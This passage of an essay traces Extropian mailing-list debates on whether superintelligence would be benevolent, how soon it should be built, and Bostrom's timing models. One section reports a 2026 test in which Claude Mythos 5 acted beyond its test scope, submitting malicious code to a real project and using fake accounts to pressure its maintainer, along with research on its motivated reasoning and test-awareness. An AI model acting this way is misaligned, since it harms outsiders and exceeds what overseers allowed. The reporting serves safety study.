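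The compromise fits Bostrom's view better than Yudkowsky's. If Bostrom was right that nobody wants to change a fundamental value, the machine would keep respecting human rights even after discovering an objective morality that required it to stop.

The thread also showed that Yudkowsky and Bostrom's real disagreement was about AIs above the human level. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not intend to let "selfish, badly programmed" AIs of less than human ability wipe out humanity, since humans might turn out to have intrinsic moral value. Bostrom asked whether he would say the same of AIs above the human level, because he did not want them to wipe him out either. Yudkowsky would not, and was content to let such minds judge for themselves. He would still oppose any attempt to destroy humanity, but he reasoned that anything intelligent enough to do it without risk of a horrible mistake could do it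 despite his opposition.

### From intelligence to safety in four steps

To reassure anyone about human survival, the argument needs four premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would find out which ones.
3. Having found out, it would act on them.
4. Acting on them would leave people alive.

Yudkowsky did not claim to know that the first premise was true. He thought an AI should act as if it were, and gave an argument for this that starts from a machine with no goals. Either something has value or nothing does. If nothing does, every choice is equally good, so that possibility can't favor any choice and drops out of the calculation. Let p be the probability that there is an objective morality, and let d be how much better it would make one action than another. The expected difference between the two actions is then

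p × d + (1 − p) × 0 = pd,

which favors the same action however small p is, as long as it isn't zero. The machine's first task would be to find out what is valuable.

Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, pointed out that the argument leaves out the possibility that some things have value for one person and not for anyone else. If this is so with probability q, and the action would make Fabulich worse off by c, he should count the difference as pd − qc, and the second term does not drop out. If p is 1 percent, d is 5, q is 30 percent and c is 100, the result is about −30. His own example was an AI that breaks him down for spare parts. The AI might be correct to value this and Fabulich correct to hate it, in which case he should not help anyone build the AI.

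The argument also doesn't show whether d is positive or negative. A machine that starts with a blank slate has no more reason to think that joy is good than that it is bad. Yudkowsky thought joy was more likely than pain to be good, but it is hard to see what suggested this to him other than the evolved feelings he told everyone to distrust. Bostrom doubted that the question made sense. When Yudkowsky asked whether Bostrom's own fundamental values were true, Bostrom (4 March 1999) answered, "I don't understand that sentence."

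Even if there are moral truths, an AI would need a way to tell that it had found them. Yudkowsky expected a growing AI to reason that if it upgraded itself a bit further, it would know for certain what was right. Den Otter (15 March 2000) compared this to chasing the horizon and asked how the AI could be sure that it had arrived. Mathematicians can check a proof and physicists can run an experiment, but nobody on the list described a comparable test for a moral conclusion. Yudkowsky (12 January 1999) had suggested defining objective morality as "the set of choices made by an SI". This removes the need for a test, but it empties the claim that smarter minds would be more moral, because an SI that killed everybody would be right by definition. He expected SIs either to all choose alike or at least to rule out some of the same choices. Such agreement would be much more impressive if the SIs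 had developed separately than if one had been copied from another.

Bostrom attacked the third premise by pointing to people who are intelligent but wicked. Philosophers still disagree about whether someone can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being at all motivated to avoid it. The view that someone can is called externalism. Yudkowsky's best defense is that the AI he had in mind would have no competing motives. That may be so, but it would be because of how he had built it. Somebody else could build an equally intelligent machine with other motives, and it could use the same knowledge of right and wrong differently, as a good con man does. Yudkowsky asked who would be dumb enough to create an AI that wanted to survive, reproduce and compete, and Bostrom suspected that many people would.

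Den Otter disputed the fourth premise. He expected a conflict between people and AIs to be much like the one between a snake, which has to eat to survive, and a rodent, which has to avoid the snake. Each is right from its own point of view, and neither has more right to live. Even if he and Yudkowsky would agree, once they were smart enough, that disassembling all lower life forms made perfect sense, this would be "fat comfort" to the life forms. He would not have been surprised if one of the eternal truths turned out to be that might makes right.

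The example of the snake and the rodent works better against the first premise than against the fourth, since an objective morality, if there is one, could settle which of them should give way. But den Otter's remark about lower life forms holds even if every other premise is true. Yudkowsky had accepted this in 1998. Brown had tried to soften it by saying that if posthumans adopted a morality people disliked, it would be because people's own values naturally led there, and that this was as much as anyone had a right to expect. Bostrom disagreed (28 February 1999), arguing that people had a right to expect more if competition among AIs produced selfish ones that annihilated humanity and took its resources.

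### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky's doubts first appeared as a precaution. By March 2000 he was planning to give his AI "suggestions", which would provide "a default and maximally happy scenario" for humanity if the machine failed to discover motives of its own. The suggestions described a Sysop Mind, a superintelligence that would protect everyone and control access to physical resources. They were close to the human-friendly defaults Bostrom had proposed the year before.

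The precaution became the main project in 2001, when Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features and mental architecture needed to produce a benevolent AI and analyzed how such a machine's psychology might differ from a human's. A special design would be little needed if every sufficiently intelligent mind became benevolent by itself. He seems to have given up the rest of the old theory gradually, over the next two years or so. By 29 December 2004 he was citing his old belief in "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" as an example of a mistake, in a message about how the questions people ask can distort one's answers.

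Yudkowsky told the story at length in a series of autobiographical posts in 2008. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he called his earlier self "Eliezer1997" and wrote that his most embarrassing error was taking "a mysterious view of morality". The title of a later post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (30 September 2008), suggests how serious he thought the error was.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky had already thought in 1998 that everyone might die, but he was willing to risk it because he believed a mind intelligent enough to do it would probably have a good reason. Once he stopped believing that, he saw the same outcome as a pointless catastrophe. He also never stopped worrying that people would specify a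 machine's values badly. In 1998 this was his reason for not giving it any values, and it later became one of his reasons for not building it yet.

### Who still defends the idea

Some philosophers still defend parts of the argument. One is David Pearce, whom Yudkowsky had mentioned on the list as someone who would have an AI serve joy. In "The Biointelligence Explosion" (2012), Pearce argued that a mind able to grasp fully what others feel could not stay indifferent to their suffering. But he doubts that digital computers can feel anything, so his argument applies better to enhanced people than to AIs. Steve Petersen, in "Superintelligence as Superethical" (2017), started from the difficulty of writing down a complicated goal in full. A superintelligence would therefore have to work out what its own goals were, and Petersen thought this reasoning might well lead it to respect the goals of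 others.

In 2022, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued more narrowly that the usual argument for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that machines will surpass people in everything depends on general intelligence, which would include the ability to reflect on goals, while the prediction that such a machine might pursue any goal depends on intelligence as mere skill at finding means. This is a good reason to be careful with the word, but a mind can reflect on its goals and still decide to keep them.

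### What a model answered and what it did

Researchers can now examine Bostrom's distinction between recognizing what is bad and being moved by it in real machines. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately left internet access on and that the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it.

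In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, with another program faking the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

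After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people, though this depended partly on the wording. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

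So a model can give the right answer about harm when asked and still do the harmful thing when it has a task to finish. This should worry anyone who expects a model to behave well because it answers ethical questions well. To that extent, the experiment supports Bostrom.

This differs somewhat from Bostrom's case, in which a wicked genius knows that an act is bad while doing it. As it attacked, Mythos 5 often either did not consider the harm or reasoned that the maintainer was simulated. It tended to take a file of instructions for AI assistants in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasoning like this, and every instance they found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They called it "motivated reasoning" and thought the motive was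 probably to complete the task. The model may therefore have failed to recognize the harm when it mattered, much as people do when they badly want to finish something. The researchers also asked about harm and scope, which are matters of fact and of rules, and a correct answer to either does not amount to a moral judgment.

The experiment also doesn't test Yudkowsky's claim of 2000, which was about minds well above the human level. Mythos 5 might be below that level. A defender of moral convergence would at least like to see behavior improve as models become more capable, but the evidence on that is mixed. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 8 percent for the older and less capable Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 mostly held back because of practical obstacles rather than because it reasoned that the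 attack would be wrong.

Anthropic's later models did much better. Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in 0.3 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But these models also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which had considered the possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become more moral or only better at recognizing a test.

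## The reply that delay would be more dangerous

In 2000 Yudkowsky thought AI might well kill everybody, but he still wanted it built as soon as possible, partly because he believed in an objective morality and partly because he expected something else to kill people first if AI took too long. Den Otter accused him of telling the public that extinction would be fine as long as the AIs found the meaning of life. Yudkowsky (15 March 2000) replied that he had actually said people would have to face the risk from AI sooner or later, and that the sooner they faced it, the less chance they had "of being wiped out by something else".

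Hanson and Forste had doubted that a superintelligence would attack people. Yudkowsky's argument here works even if the whole warning is true, as long as waiting for a safer machine would be worse.

### Nanowar before 2015

Yudkowsky had set out the practical case a year earlier, in the thread "Yudkowsky's AI (again)". Den Otter (25 March 1999) quoted his estimate that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". The danger he had in mind was nanowar, a war fought with the products of nanotechnology. He gave an early and a realistic date for each development:

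| Development | Earliest | Most realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Nanowar | 2003 | before 2015 |
| A seed AI becomes superintelligent | 2006 | 2020 |
| A human being could become the first superintelligence | 2025 | 2040 |

On the realistic dates, the war would come at least five years before the AI, so the AI's builders had to finish sooner. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005. In a post from around January 2000, Yudkowsky argued that uploading would come far too late to help because it needed more advanced nanotechnology than the weapons did, whereas an AI could run on Blue Gene, an IBM supercomputer.

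Den Otter disagreed. He thought a superintelligence would be much worse than nanotechnology in human hands, which he called "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people". He proposed moving to Mars before the trouble started and continuing the research on uploading there. He wrote that a rational person would "delay the Singularity at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself".

Yudkowsky (25 March 1999) replied within hours. He gave a self-supporting Mars colony practically no chance, and asked why he should help to build one if only den Otter was going to transcend. If everyone insisted on being first, he argued, they would all sabotage each other while the risk of a deadly war grew. A superintelligence might be kind, but there was no chance that runaway nanomachines ("goo") would leave anyone alive. He concluded that, even by den Otter's own selfish standards, den Otter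 would do best to help create an AI as fast as possible.

That evening Yudkowsky called whether superintelligences would treat people well "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He added that, even allowing for everything that had to happen first, a good outcome from superintelligence was about ten times as likely as all other good outcomes combined.

If the total chance of survival is 30 percent, about 27 points of it come from AI. Given an even chance of surviving the AI, that implies about a 55 percent chance of finishing it in time. Removing every danger except AI would raise the 27 points to 50, and increasing the chance of surviving the AI from 50 to 90 percent would raise them to 49. By Yudkowsky's own numbers, care would therefore help about as much as speed, provided that care could change the odds. He doubted that it could change them much, because he did not believe anyone could force a sufficiently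 advanced mind to do anything.

Billy Brown (26 March 1999) doubted the danger from nanotechnology and gave people "a very good chance" of surviving it even without an early seed AI. He was just as relaxed about AI, and could not imagine a superintelligence caring about anything "as prosaic as its supply of atoms". Bostrom (27 March 1999) asked him why not. Brown has been right about nanotechnology so far. No nanowar had happened by 2015 or has happened since, so people did not need a superintelligence in 2010 to save them from one.

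### The Sysop Mind

Yudkowsky (2000) reopened the argument in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* on 12 March 2000. He and den Otter agreed that an AI's motives were a coin flip and that programmers could not coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even if they wrote its source code. Yudkowsky reasoned that if all such minds arrive at the same ultimate goals, nobody can do anything about it, and it makes no difference whether the mind started as a program or as a person. If they don't, a mind might keep following its first instructions "for lack of anything better to do", which he called momentum.

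Yudkowsky's plan for the second case was the Sysop Mind (a sysop is the operator of a computer system). It would let everybody, including den Otter, upload and improve themselves, but would stop den Otter's mind from harming anyone else. To enforce this, it would have to stay more intelligent than he was. Den Otter would probably also have to go through it to affect the physical world, much as a program has to go through the operating system to reach a computer's disk. Yudkowsky doubted that this would feel like confinement, because den Otter could do anything the rules allowed as easily as if he were the Sysop.

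Den Otter expected any fully rational mind to want to survive, and therefore to want to control its surroundings and have no rivals. He treated survival as an intermediate goal, as Clemmensen had treated intelligence. Yudkowsky (13 March 2000) answered that a machine whose goal was to make shoes might have reason to destroy people who threatened that goal, but a machine whose goal was to protect people would not destroy them to protect them. This is a good answer as long as the machine keeps its goal. Den Otter (15 March 2000) said his real worry was that the machine might drop its goal altogether, because of a glitch or something nobody yet knew about such minds. He did not think anyone could trust a system that was evolving so quickly.

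Den Otter (13 March 2000) also asked, "Who monitors the Sysop?" He imagined the government proposing to put a chip in everybody to correct their behavior whenever they tried to hurt someone. Most members of the list would hate the idea, and he did not see why more intelligence should make it acceptable.

This was an awkward question on a libertarian list. Yudkowsky replied that people rightly distrust governments because humans evolved to be corruptible, but that an omniscient AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to start lusting after women. He had considered giving the programmers an override, but decided that the anxiety this would cause was worse than the danger of not having one. "We'll just have to get it right the first time," he wrote, by which he meant building a machine that could tolerate flaws. He thought that if it did not turn on people in the first few hours,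 they would be safe forever. Den Otter pointed out that a few hours might be millions of years to the Sysop.

Yudkowsky's answer about corruption covers only one kind of failure. An incorruptible machine can still do terrible things if its instructions contain a mistake, and Yudkowsky had warned Bostrom about such mistakes in 1998. When den Otter raised the possibility of a glitch, Yudkowsky acknowledged den Otter's right to hold him "fully responsible" for estimating its probability, but that right would have been of little use if the estimate had been wrong.

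Den Otter (18 March 2000) suggested building three to ten independent Sysops and carrying out only the commands that won a majority, as the Space Shuttle's computers did. Yudkowsky (26 March 2000) preferred to build the redundancy into one mind, and thought that several minds with the same architecture were "just asking for trouble". Bostrom's 1996 argument about AIs inheriting each other's values supports Yudkowsky to some extent, since Sysops that shared a fault would all vote the same way, although den Otter had asked for independent ones.

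### Thirty percent against 0.1 percent

Den Otter wanted a group of people to upload at the same time, so that nobody got a head start. A powerful but unintelligent computer would upload them after trials on rodents, dogs and monkeys. The group might then leave in separate capsules and settle any quarrels in space. He would turn to AI only in desperate situations, for example if goo was already eating the planet.

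Yudkowsky did not think the members of the group could advance at the same pace, because the first one able to rewrite its own code would leave the others behind. Even if they all became superintelligent together, he argued, they would need a peace treaty and something to enforce it, and the best enforcer would be a Sysop. He asked den Otter whether he would prefer one six-billionth of the solar system for certain or one chance in six billion of getting it all. Den Otter took the certain share, but he thought the odds were unrealistically bad, since his rivals would be a small elite rather than the whole human race.

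Yudkowsky (14 March 2000) then presented the choice as two boxes. Box A was the Sysop, which he said offered at least a 30 percent chance of survival. Box B was uploading without a Sysop, which he gave no more than a 0.1 percent chance of working for any given person. He treated everything den Otter had written about freedom and control as irrelevant. "Think like an AI," he told the list, and asked which number was larger. He hoped every major Extropian would agree on the answer.

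Den Otter asked how Yudkowsky had obtained the numbers. Yudkowsky admitted that he had pulled the 30 percent "out of thin air". He derived the 0.1 percent from symmetry, since if a thousand people upload and only one can win, each has one chance in a thousand. The arithmetic is right if there is a single winner, but den Otter expected superintelligent uploads to deter one another, as nuclear powers do, and thought 10 to 70 percent more realistic. Yudkowsky granted such a standoff perhaps a 20 to 40 percent chance of being stable, but he did not believe the uploads could ever reach it together.

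Den Otter objected that a made-up figure could be anything, including less than 0.1 percent. Yudkowsky (18 March 2000) gave up the exact figure and defended a range of 10 to 70 percent. He argued that more than 70 percent was unjustifiable because so much was unknown and nobody had seen any sign of other civilizations. Less than 10 percent, he said, would require being over 90 percent sure that advanced minds end up with hostile goals of their own, or that builders cannot give them stable goals, and nobody knew enough to be that sure.

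The argument for the lower limit fails because several moderate doubts can add up to a large one. If five things have to go right and each has an independent 60 percent chance, the chance that all five do is just under 8 percent, even though nobody is confident that any one of them will go wrong. Den Otter still accepted the range as "reasonable enough". He remarked that a patient facing those odds of surviving an operation would want a cryonics team standing by at the hospital.

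The comparison should also have included a third box, for opening neither of the others yet. Den Otter had proposed this on 13 March, when he told Yudkowsky to continue his research but hold off on the final steps until it was clear that uploading and escape into space would not work. Yudkowsky argued against waiting because an enemy might attack first, or a ban on self-improving programs might stop the project. The builders might also have to launch untested software "with missiles on the way". He also mentioned the 150,000 people who die every day, and concluded that any finished Sysop should start work immediately. But he put no probability on these dangers, and the next day he compared the two boxes as if there were no other choice.

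By the end of the month the two men disagreed mainly about how much time was left. Den Otter conceded that Yudkowsky's approach made sense if nanotechnology was easy and soon became uncontrollable, and if AI was much easier than improving people. In that case it would be the "last desperate effort of a dying race". If there was more time, he preferred gradual uploading. Yudkowsky replied that the situation really was that desperate.

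### What a year's delay costs

Bostrom had already considered waiting, in his dispute with Yudkowsky about objective morality. Bostrom (4 December 1998) imagined a case in which postponing the singularity by one year would dramatically improve everybody's chances of surviving it, and he felt "pretty sure" that waiting would then be the right thing to do. He thought there could well be a real tradeoff of this kind. He hoped that by the time people built a superintelligence they would have thought a little more about what could go wrong.

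Bostrom called a year's delay a "relatively small price". By Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die in a year, or 0.9 percent of the roughly 6 billion then alive. Counting only the living, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it raises their chance of survival by more than about 0.9 percentage points, far less than Bostrom's "dramatically" implies.

The true threshold is usually lower, because some of those who die during the wait would not have survived the singularity either. Let s be the chance of surviving a launch now and s′ the chance of surviving a launch in a year. Let d be the share of people who die in the meantime, and h the chance that some other catastrophe kills everyone first. Waiting pays if

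(1 − d)(1 − h)s′ > s.

If s is 30 percent, d is 0.9 percent and h is zero, s′ has to be only about 30.3 percent. Adding a 3 percent chance of nanowar during the year raises the required s′ to 31.2 percent. The risk of nanowar raises the requirement much more than ordinary deaths do, which is probably why Yudkowsky relied on it so heavily.

The calculation assumes that a good superintelligence would immediately save everyone still alive, that a bad one would kill everyone, and that nobody else would launch one during the year of delay. It counts every life equally, whatever the person's age, and doesn't count people not yet born. It also assumes that the dead can't be revived, which fits poorly with the Extropians' interest in cryonics. If cryonics works for some of the people who die, delay would lead to fewer permanent deaths.

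Above all, the builders have to use the year to make the machine safer. If more work can't improve the odds, s′ equals s and any delay is a pure loss. Yudkowsky often wrote as though the odds were fixed, since he and den Otter agreed that nobody could coerce an advanced mind. Yet he was also drafting instructions for the Sysop, in case instructions had an effect. He must have thought some were better than others, and if so, another year of improving and testing them might have been worthwhile.

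### Bostrom's later calculations

In his 2003 article "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom extended the question to everyone who might ever live. The stars are burning energy that a more advanced civilization could use to support people. On his most conservative estimate, each second's delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed if the aim is as many good lives as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. He calculated that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

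He added that someone who cares only about people who exist regardless of what we do must weigh that risk against those people's deaths from old age, and so has much more reason to hurry. On the figures above, raising the chance of success by one percentage point is worth a delay of about a year to the living if that chance is already very good, and three to four years if it is 30 percent.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returned to the question of what was best for people now alive. He rejected the comparison of superintelligence with Russian roulette and, like den Otter, compared it to a dangerous operation. The patient has a fatal heart disease and can have surgery now, or wait for a better surgeon and risk dying first. About 170,000 people now die each day.

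He began with a choice between launching at once and never launching. People have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. A launch with a risk x of killing everybody then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever x is below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom has since told critics that the first figure does not mean such a risk is acceptable. Few people would give up 40 fairly safe years for a 3 percent chance of 1,400, even though the average is slightly higher. He also left out future generations, whose interests had decided the matter in 2003.

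His next model includes the third box. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the launch is today, m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no time at all if the formula gives a negative number. Yudkowsky's 30 percent chance of success makes p₀ 70 percent. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, people should wait about twelve and a half years if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year. If it cuts the risk by a hundredth each year, they should wait about one year. If it achieves nothing, they should launch immediately. So even someone who cares only about the living, and accepts Yudkowsky's odds, should wait if safety research is making reasonable progress.

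The model probably overstates the harm of short waits. Bostrom gets his death rate of 2.5 percent a year by dividing one by the 40 years people have left, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population in a year. The results also depend heavily on how much people care about the distant future. In one table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, launching immediately is the best option when the risk is 50 percent and there is no progress on safety, but never launching is best in the same case when Bostrom discounts future years at 3 percent.

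Bostrom advised developers to move quickly until they are able to build a superintelligence, then perhaps pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it. He called this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and reasoned that safety researchers will learn fastest once they have the real system to study. Den Otter had also wanted to continue the research and hold back the final steps, but his reason was to leave time for uploading. Bostrom listed many ways a pause could go wrong, such as coming too early, driving the work into secret or military projects, or becoming permanent. If computers kept improving during a pause, it might also end in a sudden and more dangerous leap.

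The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as a case for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That reading is fair to the first half of Bostrom's advice. The second half requires developers to stop when they have the most to gain from continuing, and Bostrom noted that the leading company is now only a few months ahead.

### The reunion of January 2026

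On 9 January 2026 several old members of the list argued about this again in an unmoderated online discussion organized by the Human+ AI Project. Peter Voss introduced the main speakers, who were Max More, Anders Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, a transhumanist writer and designer. By then Yudkowsky was the one who wanted to stop the development of superhuman AI.

According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer openly sides with the transhumanists against Yudkowsky, More stressed the risk of not using advanced AI, arguing that everyone alive is dying of aging and AI could help prevent it. Yudkowsky stood by his 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centers in countries that broke it, and said he would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if it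 led to a conventional war.

Deaths from aging are a strong reason for speed only if one already expects a superintelligence to turn out well. If the chance of that is 95 percent, a year's delay lowers living people's chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, and even perfect safety could raise it by only five. If the chance is 1 percent, the same delay lowers their chance of survival by less than a hundredth of a point, because nearly all of those who die during the year would have died in the launch anyway. Citing deaths from aging therefore could not have persuaded Yudkowsky unless More had also convinced him that a superintelligence was likely to be safe.

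According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the video, More saw no reason why many AIs with different origins and training should all turn against people. He also argued that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent AI, and that such a regime would itself threaten humanity's future. This objection is more serious for Yudkowsky than the one about aging, because it holds even if he is right that AI is dangerous. Sandberg thought that a treaty could have real force, but that AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, because it keeps getting smaller and more efficient while bombs need huge enrichment plants.

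According to the summary, Yudkowsky also expressed some hope for uploads. He suggested that a hundred extremely cautious uploads might alter one of their number, check the results and slowly make themselves more intelligent. Many people start out friendly, he argued, and it is possible to tell whether they stay friendly as they are made smarter, which nobody can do with an AI. In March 2000 he had told den Otter that either of them might make a terrible mistake while improving himself, and so might a seed AI. He added, "Of the three, I'll trust the seed AI."

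## Whether warning of danger broke the principle of optimism

Hanson, Forste, the young Yudkowsky and others answered the warnings by disputing what a superintelligence would do, or how soon people should build one. Optimism was one of the movement's principles, so members could also have called anyone who spread such warnings a poor Extropian, but posts that do so are hard to find in the archive. Members mostly used words like "defeatist" and "Luddite" against other targets, and the fiercest attack on dynamic optimism came from Yudkowsky while he was urging everyone to build a superintelligence quickly.

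### A principle that did not exist

In August 1996 the worry was that people took Extropians for greater optimists than they were. More was collecting suggestions for a new version of the principles, and More (21 August 1996) agreed with Forste that people had an "annoying tendency" to invent a principle of "boundless optimism". They were presumably running together Boundless Expansion and Dynamic Optimism. More thought of writing "limitless" instead. (Another member pointed out that Limitless Improvement would make "LIBIDO" a possible mnemonic. Forste was wary, because people in other forums were already accusing Extropians of being sex maniacs.)

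Newspapers had encouraged the mistake. *The Tomorrow People*, an Observer profile (McClellan, 1995), introduced the Extropians as "a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" who thought it was time to stop fretting about the future.

The change of name two years later was also about how Extropians sounded. In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) wrote that many people had liked the word "dynamic", but a member named Dan had reported some who didn't. More accepted that it reminded them of "dynamic tension", Charles Atlas's bodybuilding method. "Active" would contrast with "passive", but he wanted a word that also implied rationality. "Practical" seemed to him to imply both action and a critical mind, without a New Age flavor.

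Broderick (13 September 1998) thought the word "practical" was a little musty, like a Victorian handbook for self-taught mechanics. He leaned towards Dan's suggestion, "Critical Optimism". He also liked "skeptical", but thought it often put people off. In the finished version, Max More kept "practical" and used Dan's word to explain it, writing that practical optimism "means critical optimism".

They wanted a name that nobody could mistake for mindless cheerfulness. Neither of them mentioned the dangers of AI, although the list was discussing Vinge's singularity that month and Broderick was arguing with Yudkowsky that week about what goals an AI should have.

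The wording under the new name gave a critic something more definite to attack. In version 3.0, More wrote that living well "requires dismissing gloom, defeatism, and negativism". He said Extropians would acknowledge problems but would "not allow them to dominate our thinking and our direction", and that they preferred to be for things rather than against them and to create solutions rather than protest.

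### "Singularity: Just Say No!"

The critic appeared in January 1999, in a thread that Chris Wolcomb had opened about stopping the singularity. Sandberg (16 January 1999) quoted much of Wolcomb's post in reply. Wolcomb called the singularity "a direct assault on my freedom", because other people would create it and he would then have to be assimilated or weeded out. He imagined founding an Anti-Singularity Party. He knew that some would accuse him of restricting the freedom to build seed AIs, but he wanted to "fight tyranny with tyranny" and saw no difference between that restriction and forcing a singularity on him.

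Sandberg partly agreed with him. He called the idea of the singularity then popular on the list defeatist and collectivist. He said its supporters treated a sudden, all-powerful singularity as inevitable, and dismissed counterarguments by saying that the minds involved would be too intelligent for anyone to reason about. He joked about "Uncle Eli's Shop of Technological Determinism", where every history comes with a singularity included. As Sandberg remembered it, Vinge had described something more like the industrial revolution, a process that would speed up the whole of society. Sandberg thought people might change the future just by analyzing where it seemed to be going and working against it.

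Sandberg thought Wolcomb strayed from Extropian ideas only in wanting to use force. He proposed instead that individuals improve themselves until they could resist being absorbed into huge collective minds, which might make such minds uneconomical.

A reply of 17 January 1999, whose sender's name is missing from the archive, came closer to calling the fear itself un-Extropian. The writer imagined reptilian minds dreading domination by mammalian ones, although people now regard the added layers of the brain as an enrichment. The writer saw the same attitude in calls to "fight the future", and said the Extropian response to such changes was to "embrace and extend". But the comparison assumes that the old mind survives inside the new one. Wolcomb doubted this, and answered in a passage quoted by Brown (18 January 1999) that people were just as likely to be "fully *erased*". Brown thought a sudden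 singularity unlikely, but said that the only useful thing anyone could do was to make sure seed AIs were sane, in case one of them worked.

### Yudkowsky's minefield

Yudkowsky joined in during the early hours of 18 January. "Screw dynamic optimism," he wrote, in a passage that More (1999) quotes in *Dynamic optimism*. "The future isn't a playground, it's a minefield." He added that this minefield was unusual because blind panic would kill people even faster than blind enthusiasm. His reasons were that people always find military uses for new technologies, and that progress keeps making it cheaper to wipe out human life. Mindplex's account of the January 2026 reunion mentions a later version of this idea, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

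So he feared deliberate misuse, above all of nanotechnology, and was not warning anyone off superintelligence. In another line of the same post, which Wolcomb (19 January 1999) quoted, he asked whether it wouldn't be ironic if Wolcomb delayed the seed AI, "got smothered in goo", and missed a singularity that would have been delightful.

Two weeks earlier, Yudkowsky (1999) had named a seed AI as "our best hope" in *Major Technologies*, and runaway nanomachines or a nuclear war provoked by nanotechnology as the most likely killers. He expected the outcome to be settled by about 2025. He wanted researchers at the nanotechnology company Zyvex to work in threes, submit to the best available truth tests and, if possible, keep their equipment on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon. He was much less worried about AI. Yudkowsky (5 January 1999) told Brown that making a seed AI sane was mostly a matter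 of "not doing stupid things", and that he had already written down most of the major precautions.

More did not dispute that there was a minefield, but he told Yudkowsky to find out what the principle of optimism meant before equating it with "raving optimism". He said the principle was now called practical optimism and did not imply a future without dangers, problems or challenges.

Half an hour later Yudkowsky (18 January 1999) quoted the sentences about dismissing gloom and not letting problems dominate, and said he disagreed with them. He thought negative states of mind called on a higher order of intelligence than positive ones, for evolutionary reasons he did not explain. He also thought problems *should* dominate people's thinking. People should worry first about survival and the singularity, and only then about creating the Culture, the rich and easygoing society of Iain M. Banks's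 novels. He objected to "blathering about the rewards" while refusing to acknowledge the dangers, and wrote that "someone has to keep track of the threats."

Curt Adams (18 January 1999) answered that the principle ruled out only defeatist states of mind. Its list did not include fear, worry or even panic, all of which he thought had their place. He had disliked the principle's old name because it reminded him of the "brain-dead optimism" of sales seminars, but he had never thought the Extropy Institute was recommending that. He thought solutions and opportunities should dominate people's thinking, and he found he was far more productive when enthusiastic.

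Sandberg (19 January 1999) thought evolution had produced different kinds of intelligence for good and bad moods, and that good moods helped with communication and social life, which were very important to human ancestors. He feared that people who prepared for the singularity as "humorless nanosurvivalists" might survive it but never reach the Culture. He thought a sane person could keep both risks and possibilities in mind.

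The principle did acknowledge dangers, as More said, but that didn't answer Yudkowsky's second objection, about how much attention dangers should get. Adams's suggestion makes their disagreement look small, because someone designing a precaution thinks about a problem and a solution at once. The disagreement is larger when nobody has a solution yet, because members who wanted to focus mainly on solutions might then drop the subject, while Yudkowsky would have had them keep thinking about it.

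In the thread, Yudkowsky rejected the principle but wanted a seed AI soon, while Wolcomb, who had begun by wanting to stop it, listed dynamic optimism among the things people would need to take "full responsibility" for how seed AIs were made. This was contrary to the usual expectation that optimists hurry and pessimists hold back.

### A forecast, a motive and a rule

Max More used "optimism" to mean several things in version 3.0 of the Extropian Principles, and warning of danger conflicts with some of them much more than with others.

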